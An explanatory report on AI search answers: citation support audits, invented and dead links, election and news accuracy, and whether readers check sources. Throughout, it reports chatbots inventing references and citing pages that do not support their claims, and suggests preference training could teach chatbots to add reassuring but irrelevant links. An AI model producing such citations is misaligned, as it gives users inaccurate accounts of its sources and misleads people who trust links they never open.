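Companies can also pay to appear in a chatbot. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were bringing in money at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which presents the income as a way to pay for the free version. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and a total of 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August, so it had grown about fivefold in two months. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a format that shows product pictures while the user waits for ChatGPT to make an image.

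In ChatGPT, one system picks the advertisements and another writes the answer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries to find suitable ads, while a language model reads the chat and suggests others. The stated reason for the separation is to keep a fault in the advertising system from delaying replies. The separation probably also makes it harder for advertisers to change the answer.

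Separating advertisements from answers does not keep promotional pages out of the sources. A clinic that sells traction could reach someone with back pain through an advertisement or through a page that ChatGPT cites, and only the advertisement is easy to recognise as promotion.

### More pages and no pop-ups

An AI answer can, however, draw on far more pages than most people would open from a ranked list. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, ChatGPT's answers cited almost 15 pages on average. The reader also avoids the pages' pop-ups, paywalls and consent dialogs. If each of 15 pages had a dialog that took seven seconds, as in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, dismissing them all would take nearly two minutes.

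The reader may learn less from those extra pages than their number suggests. In the comparison by Kirsten and colleagues, Google's ordinary list covered as many points as the best AI system, even counting only the titles and short extracts on the results page. Someone who skims ten extracts can therefore get about the same range of points without opening anything. The AI answer still saves them from combining those points themselves, which is useful when the question involves a comparison.

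An AI answer with many links can also rest on a single source. In December 2025, hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to fight, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Paul as the winner. It cited several pages, but only one made that claim, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

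## Whether the cited page supports the claim

As the overview about Jake Paul illustrates, a link in an AI answer shows only that the software connected a page with a sentence. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting websites into AI answers, warns that a system may cite a page for a claim the page doesn't support, or only to disagree with it.

### How a claim loses its source

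When a chatbot answers from memory, none of its sentences has a source. Even when it has searched the web, it may link only some of its sentences to sources.

In other cases the model writes a sentence from its training, and the software attaches a link to a page it found on the same subject. Outsiders can't see this happen inside a commercial chatbot, but they can look for signs of it. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) found claims with exact dates or names that did not appear in the linked YouTube videos. They suspect that the model added these details from its training.

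A sentence can also merge several sources. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example of a sentence crediting cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol. One linked page covers cardiovascular health and another covers cholesterol, so a reader has to open both to confirm the sentence. If the chatbot keeps only one link and puts it at the end, that link appears to support the whole sentence.

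Shortening a source can also distort its claims. Words that limit a claim, such as "on weak evidence", are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them.

Sometimes the link leads to a copy, such as a news site's rewrite of a press release, or to a page that has disappeared. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes a similar case in which Google's Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The Wikipedia page credited "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled Le Monde article.

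Finally, the reference may never have existed. A language model can produce a web address or a journal reference the same way it produces any other text, by continuing a familiar pattern.

One sentence can fail in two of these ways. Suppose a chatbot replies, "Traction doesn't work for back pain, though autotraction beats mechanical traction for sciatica", and links to Cochrane's later, 32-trial review. The first half leaves out the review's warning about weak evidence. The second half comes from the earlier edition, so the link doesn't support it. A reader who clicks will see a genuine Cochrane page on the right subject, with a conclusion close to the first half of the sentence, and may well stop checking.

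### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues defined two measures of citation support:

citation recall = (claims that their citations fully support) / (all claims that need a source)

citation precision = (citations that support their claim) / (all citations)

They counted every statement about the world as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They left out questions to the user and the chatbot's remarks about itself. To judge support, a person asked whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence if it began "According to the cited pages". Each sentence counted as one claim, so a single unsupported detail made the whole sentence fail. For precision, a link that supported only part of a sentence still counted if the sentence's links together supported all of it and no single link did, as in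 the cycling example.

Here is a short invented answer about traction, in which every link goes to Cochrane's later review:

| Sentence | Link | Does the link support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Traction makes little difference to pain." | Yes | Yes |
| "It makes little difference to return to work." | Yes | Yes |
| "Autotraction beats mechanical traction for sciatica." | Yes | No |
| "Most people find it comfortable." | No | There is no link |

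Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Two of the three links support their sentence, so citation precision is 67%.

Precision and recall can change independently. If the chatbot deleted the link on the autotraction sentence, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% and the reader would be no better off. If it instead added a link about posture to the first sentence, precision would fall to 50% and recall would not change. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. For this answer it is 57%.

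### The first large measurement

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat 1,450 questions each. The questions came from sources such as old Google searches, new Reddit posts and the entrance exam of an Oxford college. The researchers left out ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard because neither put citations in its text at the time. Thirty-four people judged the answers and found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

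People also rated how useful each answer seemed, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision. A correlation that strong was probably calculated from the averages of the four systems, which gives only four data points. The researchers suggested that it arose because some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it often strays from the question.

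These systems have changed a great deal since, and the percentages are out of date. Audits of other systems in 2025 still found high failure rates. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello cite an audit of "deep research" agents, which search many pages and write a long report, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Xu and colleagues cite an evaluation of models with web access in which between 50% and 90% of statements were not fully supported.

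### AI Overviews in 2026

Xu and colleagues tested the overviews that they had collected in March and April 2026. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single facts and then compared every fact with the full text of the pages the overview cited. The check covered 98,020 claims in 7,491 overviews:

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
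| Support in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) |
| The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |

The bottom three rows add up to 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine. A typical overview contained about a dozen claims, and only 42% of overviews had support for every claim. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half the claims had support.

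The improvement from 51.5% in 2023 to 89% is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the two teams counted differently. Liu and colleagues required a sentence's own links to support all of it. Xu and colleagues checked single facts and accepted support from any page the overview cited. If a sentence contains three facts and each has an independent 89% chance of support, the whole sentence has a 70% chance, which is still well above 51.5%.

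The figure of one in nine is uncertain. The software did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, and many of the failed claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. A strict reader might also reject the claims with vaguer support, which would raise the share to 15.4%. For example, no source gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but one gave the time for 2025 and another gave the ceremony's usual length. Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts and disagreed with only two, both of which had been too lenient.

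Health had the best result, with 94.8% of claims supported, but the sample contained only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. The result may not hold for someone asking about their own back. The worst result, 48% for the climate category, is mostly a measurement error. Many of those searches were for weather forecasts, which had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages.

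The overviews that cited more credible sites were not noticeably more accurate about what those sites said. Choosing better pages would therefore not be enough to fix the problem, because the errors arise when the model writes the overview.

### Answers that cite videos

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello cite a study of more than 50,000 health searches in which AI Overviews linked to YouTube more often than to any hospital, government health site or medical association. To test whether such videos support the claims they are cited for, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,109 questions, about half of them medical, and told it to back its claims with YouTube videos. This produced 11,943 claim-video pairs. They transcribed the videos and had three language models judge each pair.

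The judges disagreed about how many claims were unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast found just under 4% of medical claims unsupported. GPT-5.2 was much stricter and rejected 12% to 19% of claims, depending on the subject. Most of the gap came from how the judges treated exaggeration. If a speaker says that stretching may help some people and the answer states that it helps, one judge may call this a fair summary and another an overstatement. The two lenient judges mostly objected to details that the video did not contain. All three rarely found outright contradictions.

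Transcripts also miss what appears on screen. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos themselves for about 1,000 pairs, half of which it had rejected, it accepted about a quarter of its earlier rejections.

These error rates are in the same range as those for overviews, but mistakes are harder to find. A reader can search a web page for a word in seconds, while a claim about traction might come from any minute of a 40-minute talk.

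### Dead links and invented references

A link that doesn't open can't support anything. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated two kinds of dead link by looking up each address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and had since gone. If it had none, they counted the address as invented:

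invented links = dead links − links to pages that once existed

The archive is incomplete, so a few of the pages counted as invented may have been real. Across ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. Google's deep research agent had the highest rates. It gave about 113 links per answer, and about 15 of them pointed to pages that had probably never existed. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, and most of its dead links had once led to real pages.

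For four OpenAI models that weren't deep research agents, the archive had no copy of any dead link. That fits the idea that these models sometimes composed an address instead of copying it from a search result, though each model gave only 300 to 400 links. Rao and colleagues then put 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields to three newer models:

| Model | Links per answer | Dead links, all fields | Dead links, medicine |
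|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 9.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 4.2% | 5.3% |

The model with the fewest links had the most reliable ones, so a long list of references is not evidence of careful sourcing. The ranking of the other two models is uncertain. When the researchers recounted a fifth of the questions with a different tool, GPT-5.1 had 16.0% dead links and Claude 4.9%, the reverse of the order in the table. When the models could use that tool to test their own links before answering, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three.

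A working link can still lead to a poor source. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) collected 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave for 30 questions in July 2025. They scored each reference out of 20 for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48, and Tencent's Hunyuan came last with 11.65. The researchers gave dead or invented references the lowest marks for accuracy and relevance, but judged their authority from whatever details were available. Since an invented reference can name a distinguished journal, this may be why Alibaba's Qwen came second for authority but last for both accuracy and relevance.

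Language models get academic references wrong more often when they have nothing to look up. *BizSage* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models working alone invented between 14% and 95% of their references, a range so wide that the subject and the model must matter a great deal. It also describes an AI research agent whose references were nearly all genuine, although about 40% came from unrelated fields. Software that only checks whether a paper exists would miss that problem.

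Audits can also report problems that don't exist. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about AI could not be found. After a reader queried the figure, a second check traced the missing references to the papers' own source files and showed that the software had caused the result. Rao and colleagues' counts also rely on software, but they checked a sample of their unclear cases in a real browser and found that 89% were live or only blocked automated visitors.

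### News answers

For the study by the EBU and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They based the questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", on ones audiences had asked, and collected the answers in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%.

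Much of the sourcing figure comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. When asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France sketch as if it were news. It also added words to the quotation and linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information in the answer.

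The set-up probably made sourcing harder than in ordinary use, because each question began with an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. A chatbot that found nothing suitable may have claimed more than its sources supported. The judges worked for the broadcasters whose material they were checking, although, according to DW (2025), they did not know which chatbot had written each answer.

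Accuracy depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. An earlier BBC study had found significant problems in 51% of answers, and the figure was 37% when the BBC's journalists repeated it. The chatbots also became more willing to answer, declining 0.5% of questions, down from 3%.

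Other tests of news citations in the same period were also critical. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, compared eight AI search engines in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which Allaham and Diakopoulos cite among the work that led to their own audit. Xu and colleagues mention a test in which ChatGPT's search feature confidently credited the wrong source in most cases.

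### A supported claim can still be false

Audits of citation support compare an answer with its links, so they miss errors in the linked pages. For The Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) collected more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, using addresses in every US county. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT named the wrong congressional district and cited a website that listed the same wrong district. Citation recall and precision for that claim would both be 100%. Much of the site's content was AI-generated, and its owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", corrected the mistake when the reporters contacted him.

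Across all the guides, the chatbots left out the congressional district 48% of the time. When they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time.

A cited page can also support a claim that was correct when the page was written but is now out of date, such as a registration deadline on an official page from 2024. In October 2026, Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report of the results, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

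Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit said it got similar results on Claude's website.

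The number and type of links in an answer are a poor guide to whether it is right. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots with web search turned on voting questions about ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They judged 71% of the English answers accurate and complete and 12% outdated or wrong. Most of the rest left out something a voter needed. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash came close at 84%, although the two cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Meta's Muse Spark often cited Facebook and Instagram, but its answers were no worse when it did. Only 55% of the answers to the same questions in Spanish were accurate and complete.

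Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that researchers at Forum AI got a worse result in another test, with at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers to election questions. The three election tests used different questions and models, so they don't show a trend. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely than in the country as a whole.

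### Ranked search misleads too

Chatbot error rates mean little without error rates for the alternative. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters would spend hours researching their options in a county clerk's office. He added that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over AI tools, but that the tools were becoming more accurate.

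Chatbots do well at rejecting false claims. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". De la Fuente and colleagues also asked six chatbots leading questions containing false or misleading claims about elections, and none agreed with more than 4% of them.

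In ranked search, the extract under a link comes from the linked page, so the page nearly always supports it. The extract can still mislead because the software cuts it short. An extract from the earlier edition of the Cochrane review might show only the sentence about autotraction, and the reader would have to open the page to learn that the finding concerned sciatica.

The pages are often no better sourced than an AI answer. Many websites credited elephants with a feat of self-recognition that dolphins had performed, and the Wikipedia page about Musk led readers to the same paywall whether they came from Gemini or Google. Readers also make mistakes, and in the experiment by Xu, Feng and Chen, some participants copied the wrong name from a correct page.

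In the audit by Xu and colleagues, half of the links on the first page of ordinary results led to social platforms, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. But the top ordinary result, which people are most likely to open, came from a slightly more credible site, on average, than the overview's sources did.

A fair comparison would also measure citation recall for ordinary web pages. A clinic's page that promises relief through traction but cites no trials would score zero, and a reader who found it in search results would have as little evidence to check as someone given an unsourced chatbot answer.

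## Whether readers check

Readers have to open a link to see whether the source supports the claim. Browsing records and laboratory studies show that they rarely open the links in AI answers, but the reasons are harder to establish.

### How often people open the links

In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app record the web addresses they visited. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), when a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. They clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They stopped browsing after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without.

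The app did not record the contents of the results pages, so the researchers ran every search again in April and counted a click when the next address a person had visited matched a link on the new page. This method probably undercounts clicks, because some links had changed by April and a click on a result that had since disappeared looked like a visit to an unrelated site. The researchers also collected only the first three sources of each overview. Agarwal and Sen, who used a browser extension on desktop computers, counted 0.61 organic clicks per search when they hid overviews, far more than the 15% in the Pew records suggests. Layout also matters, because an overview on a phone may show no sources until the reader taps "Show more".

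The gap between 8% and 15% is a correlation, because Google chose which searches got an overview. It produced one for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 18% of all searches. Someone who asks a question may find a short answer on the page and stop there even without an overview, while someone who types a shop's name wants to visit its website.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used the same records to compare similar searches. Their model allowed for the number of words, the use of a question word, the presence of both a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click. For a search with no question word and no noun-verb pair, an overview multiplied the odds of a click on an ordinary result by

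e^(−0.68 + 0.019 × number of words)

which is 0.53 for a two-word search and 0.61 for a ten-word one. The association therefore survives the comparison, but the model can't allow for what each person wanted, and the researchers make no causal claim. The causal evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which hid overviews at random.

Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* reports that, in a 2025 commercial study, 19% of people searching on phones and 7.4% of those on desktops clicked a link in an overview. These are shares of people, while Pew's 1% is a share of visits, so the two results may describe similar behaviour. Someone with a 1% chance of clicking on each visit has a 1 − 0.99^n chance of clicking at least once in n visits, which is about 8% after eight visits and 19% after 21. The typical participant scrolled through only 30% of an overview,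 so many never saw the links further down.

In a laboratory test, Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over or clicked references at low rates. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students hovered more than they clicked, perhaps because a preview was enough.

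The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with Alibaba's Qwen, whose references had scored lowest for accuracy. The researchers report rates, so we can't tell how many of the 12 students checked at least once. Some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, may also have seemed too familiar for the answers to need checking.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical searches, reports that 327 of 3,481 Google overviews, about 9%, cited no sources, leaving readers no link to open. The rest cited 8.5 on average. Questions whose overviews cited no sources were almost twice as long on average as the others, so people who describe a medical problem in detail may be the least able to check the answer.

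### Where people look

Eye tracking can show what people read before they decide whether to click. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 36 people in a Melbourne laboratory. Each person completed ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity, on copies of Google results pages with an AI Overview at the top. They had no time limit and could open any of the ranked results.

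On average, people looked at the overview for 27 seconds and at the ranked results for 15, although the ranked results contained 2.8 times as many words. They spent 59% of their viewing time on the overview and 9% on the first ranked result. In an earlier study of pages with only ranked results, people spent 31% of their viewing time on the first result. The studies used different people and page designs, so this comparison is rough.

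People relied on the overview most when they only had to recall or look up a fact. They spent 33 seconds on it and 13.5 on the ranked results. When a task required them to understand a subject, they spent 26 seconds on the overview and 18.5 on the results, a difference that could be due to chance.

The links in the overviews did not work with the eye-tracking equipment, so the researchers removed them. The experiment therefore can't show whether people look at the links in an AI answer. Four participants complained that the overview did not cite its sources, so at least some readers notice when links are missing.

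Of the 33 people who answered questions about trust, 15 found the ranked results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the overview and six gave mixed or neutral answers. Eight mentioned the need to check the overview, and one described using the ranked results to confirm it. Someone who reads "little or no difference" in an overview about traction can look for the same words in the Cochrane extract just below it. This check is quick and sensible, but click data would not record it. All 36 participants had university degrees, so they may check more often than most people.

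Cursor movements offer weaker evidence on a much larger scale. Search Engine Journal published an analysis of 846,000 American Google sessions from February and March 2026. People stayed on Google longer when an overview appeared, and went back over the page to reread and compare. The cursor often follows the eyes when someone is reading actively, but it is a poor guide to where a distracted person is looking. People may also have stayed longer only because there was more to read.

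### What a missing click can mean

A count of clicks on the overview's links doesn't distinguish among readers who don't click, even if some were misinformed and others checked the answer elsewhere. Suppose three people read that traction makes little difference to back pain, and none of them clicks a link. The first has a correct answer and needs nothing more. The second has read an answer to a slightly different question and leaves misinformed. The third opens a new tab and searches for the Cochrane review.

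The Pew records give some evidence about checking because they include what people did next. Out of every 100 visits to a page with an overview, people clicked a link in the overview once, clicked an ordinary result eight times, and stopped browsing 26 times. After the other 65 or so, they searched Google again or went to another site. The share was similar for pages without an overview, at about 69 in 100. Some of those searches and site visits must have been checks, but others were the next thing the person wanted to do. The researchers had the text of every search, so they could estimate checking better by looking for people who searched for the same subject again.

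In the same 2025 study that Search Engine Land reported, people used overviews to get their bearings, then confirmed important decisions outside Google, usually on the sites of brands or authorities they trusted. According to the newsletter Growth Memo, which published this finding, the study was sponsored by Garrett French, head of a company called Xofu. The finding suggests that people check more when the stakes are higher, but it doesn't show how often they check.

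To separate the three cases, researchers need to know both whether the answer was right and what else the person opened:

| Evidence | Was the answer right? | Did the person check elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center's browsing records | Unknown | Only the next page is known |
| Ouyang and Narechania's student test | Not reported | Not recorded |
| Allawati and colleagues' eye tracking | Unknown | Only reading on the results page and pages opened from it |
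| Yazan and colleagues' experiment | Known, because the researchers chose it | Known for pages opened in the tracked browser |

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants opened no outside page for 36% to 38% of the questions. They were no more likely to open one when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that people don't reliably sense which answers need checking. The answers they leave unchecked are then wrong about as often as the rest, so we can infer little from a missing click about whether the reader was well informed.

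Some participants may have rejected a wrong answer from their own knowledge without opening anything. The researchers also chose the questions because sources conflicted on them, so errors were harder to notice than usual. An obviously absurd answer would probably prompt more checking.

### Links as a sign of reliability

A link can reassure a reader who never opens it. Li and Aral tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read answers to nine set questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, and Li and Aral randomly presented the same words as either an AI answer or ordinary search results. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answer was on seven-point scales.

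On average, people trusted the text less when it appeared as an AI answer. This is the least certain of the results, because the difference did not hold up in one of the researchers' statistical checks. The evidence was clearer that people trusted AI answers more, and were more willing to share them with a friend, when the answers came with references.

The researchers made some of the references valid and others broken or invented, and trust rose either way. The simplest explanation is that most people did not open the links, or did not let what they found affect their rating. References raised trust more among people without a college degree. For six of the nine questions, including those on vaccines and gun control, the researchers found no reliable effect.

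Participants who saw an AI answer with reference links clicked more and spent longer on the answer than those who saw one without links. However, people with more trust in the AI answers clicked more but spent less time on the answers, so extra clicks don't necessarily mean careful checking.

Other features unrelated to accuracy also changed people's trust. One version of the page showed the share of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful, a number the researchers drew at random. People trusted the answer less when the number was low than when it was high. Colouring the text to show the model's confidence lowered trust, even when some of the colours marked high confidence. A note explaining how AI search works made no difference on average.

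Votes on questions that people chose themselves give similar evidence. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes from the public collection in which Yazan and colleagues had looked for hard questions. Voters did not know which two AI systems had written the answers. The researchers estimated how different features of an answer went with winning, using a standard model for contests between pairs:

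P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference in strength between answers A and B. If the answers are otherwise equal but A is one unit ahead on the researchers' normalised count of citations, d is 0.209 and A wins about 55% of the time.

The researchers then had a language model compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. The coefficient for winning was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Both correspond to a winning rate of about 57%, so voters favored answers with irrelevant links almost as much as answers with useful ones. This is a correlation. Longer answers also tended to win, so an answer with many irrelevant links may have won because it was fuller or better written.

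People who know the subject well seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar contest in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. They preferred answers with relevant citations attached to the right claims, and length influenced them less than it did visitors to Search Arena. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these judgments in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

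Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller set of 169 comparisons judged by people with doctoral training. These judges also marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. Judges in both sets had access to the cited sources, but visitors to Search Arena also had links to follow, so access alone probably doesn't explain why the two groups differed. Researchers are used to reading references critically and may recognise papers without opening them.

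Companies use votes like these to train and rank their models, so a chatbot trained on general users' preferences could learn to add links that look reassuring but don't support its claims.

### Who checks, and what a friendly tone does

People have to decide whether checking is worth the effort before they know what they will find. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribution Gradients* that reading cited sources takes effort and that a link gives little indication of the evidence behind it, which information foraging theory would call a weak scent. There is also a lot to check. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking.

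In one experiment, trust in chatbots predicted checking better than any other trait or attitude measured. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open another source, but more likely to send the experiment's chatbot another message asking it to confirm its own answer. People were more likely to open ordinary web pages when they thought a question was difficult for a chatbot.

People who knew more about AI terms and tools did not check more often, but they gave better answers when the chatbot was wrong. They may have judged the sources better once they opened them.

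The friendly tone that made people agree with more wrong answers did not change how often they checked. Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflicted, the tone influenced people without their noticing. The experiment was fairly small, so it could have missed a modest effect on checking. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the friendly one, so the contrast was limited.

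Afterwards, the researchers asked people how they had decided what to trust. Of the 199 people, 33 described checking every answer, 115 said it depended, and 51 did not mention checking. Many relied on whether an answer sounded wrong. One person, who used ChatGPT all day, said they "kind of blindly trust it". The most common reason for accepting an answer was that several sources agreed. But people had seen the chatbot's answer first, and the researchers think people often stopped checking as soon as one other source matched it.

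These accounts don't match the browser records closely. Only 33 people described checking every answer, but 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions. Some people may have opened pages to find the answer without thinking of this as checking the chatbot.

### How much people checked under ranked search

People didn't check carefully even before AI answers arrived. In the Pew records, about two-thirds of all searches, with or without an overview, ended with the user going to another Google page or leaving Google without clicking any result. Checking requires a second source, or at least the extracts on the results page. Opening one result doesn't count, because people often click to find the answer.

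We can use Agarwal and Sen's figures to estimate the maximum share of searches that included a second website. When they hid overviews, about 46 of every 100 affected searches led to an outside website, and those 100 searches produced about 61 organic clicks. If 46 of those clicks were first visits, about 15 remain, so at most about 15 searches in 100 included a second website. The same calculation gives about 10 for people who saw overviews. These figures don't include anyone who checked by starting a new search, but they suggest that most people using ranked links relied on one page or none.

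In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw the text as an AI answer clicked more and spent more time on it than those who saw it as ordinary search results, so the AI label may have made them slightly more careful. But in an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), which Yazan and colleagues describe, people who answered medical questions with an AI tool looked for outside confirmation less often and answered less accurately than people without one.

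A person who opens one page from a ranked list has usually not verified the claim, but they have seen who published it. Someone who reads the same claim in an AI answer has to click to see the publisher, so the 1% is more worrying than a similar lack of checking in ranked search.

But more searching does not always help. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which people searched online to judge whether news articles were true. Searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable pages when they searched.

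## What people learn and decide when the answer comes ready-made

People also read to learn a subject or to decide what to do. Someone who looks up traction today may face another decision about their back next month, and will handle it better if they remember why the evidence is weak. To measure this longer-term loss, researchers have tested what people know after using a chatbot or a search engine, and scored the decisions they make with each.

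### Eight days of learning about nutrition

In *Learning by Chatting*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) give the most detailed record of the learning process. They recruited 80 people through Prolific who had some knowledge of nutrition and an interest in it, and randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT and half to use Google. The Google group added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI Overview, and sent screenshots to prove it.

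On each of eight weekdays, participants received a topic, such as how to eat well while travelling. They spent at least 10 minutes learning about it with their tool and at least 20 minutes writing a diary entry about how they had learned. Afterwards they took a test with nine multiple-choice and four open questions, one of which asked for a three-day meal plan.

| | ChatGPT | Google without AI Overviews |
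|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 40 | 40 |
| People who finished | 14 | 21 |
| Short test before the study, out of 3 | 1.64 | 1.48 |
| Final test, out of 17 | 11.62 | 12.86 |
| Read a nutrition label correctly, before the study | 64% | 62% |
| Read the same label correctly, after the study | 57% | 95% |
| Compared plant and animal protein correctly, after the study | 21% | 57% |

The ChatGPT group scored 1.24 points lower on the final test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069, which corresponds to a one-sided test, one that looks only for a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. The data are consistent with a true gap of nearly three points in Google's favour, and also with a slight advantage for ChatGPT. The paper's abstract makes a firmer claim, that the ChatGPT group had worse learning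 outcomes on average.

The clearest gaps were on two multiple-choice questions that asked people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. The groups did about equally well on the nutrition label question before the study, but afterwards 20 of the 21 Google users got it right, compared with eight of the 14 ChatGPT users. Judging by the diaries, this may be because Google users came across pictures of real labels, while several ChatGPT users complained that they had only descriptions, and one used products from the pantry instead. On the protein question, participants noted that ChatGPT suggested meat unless told otherwise.

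Mittal and colleagues compared the groups on all nine multiple-choice questions. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" difference more than a third of the time. The label result is harder to dismiss than the other, because the groups started at the same level and the diaries contain a possible explanation.

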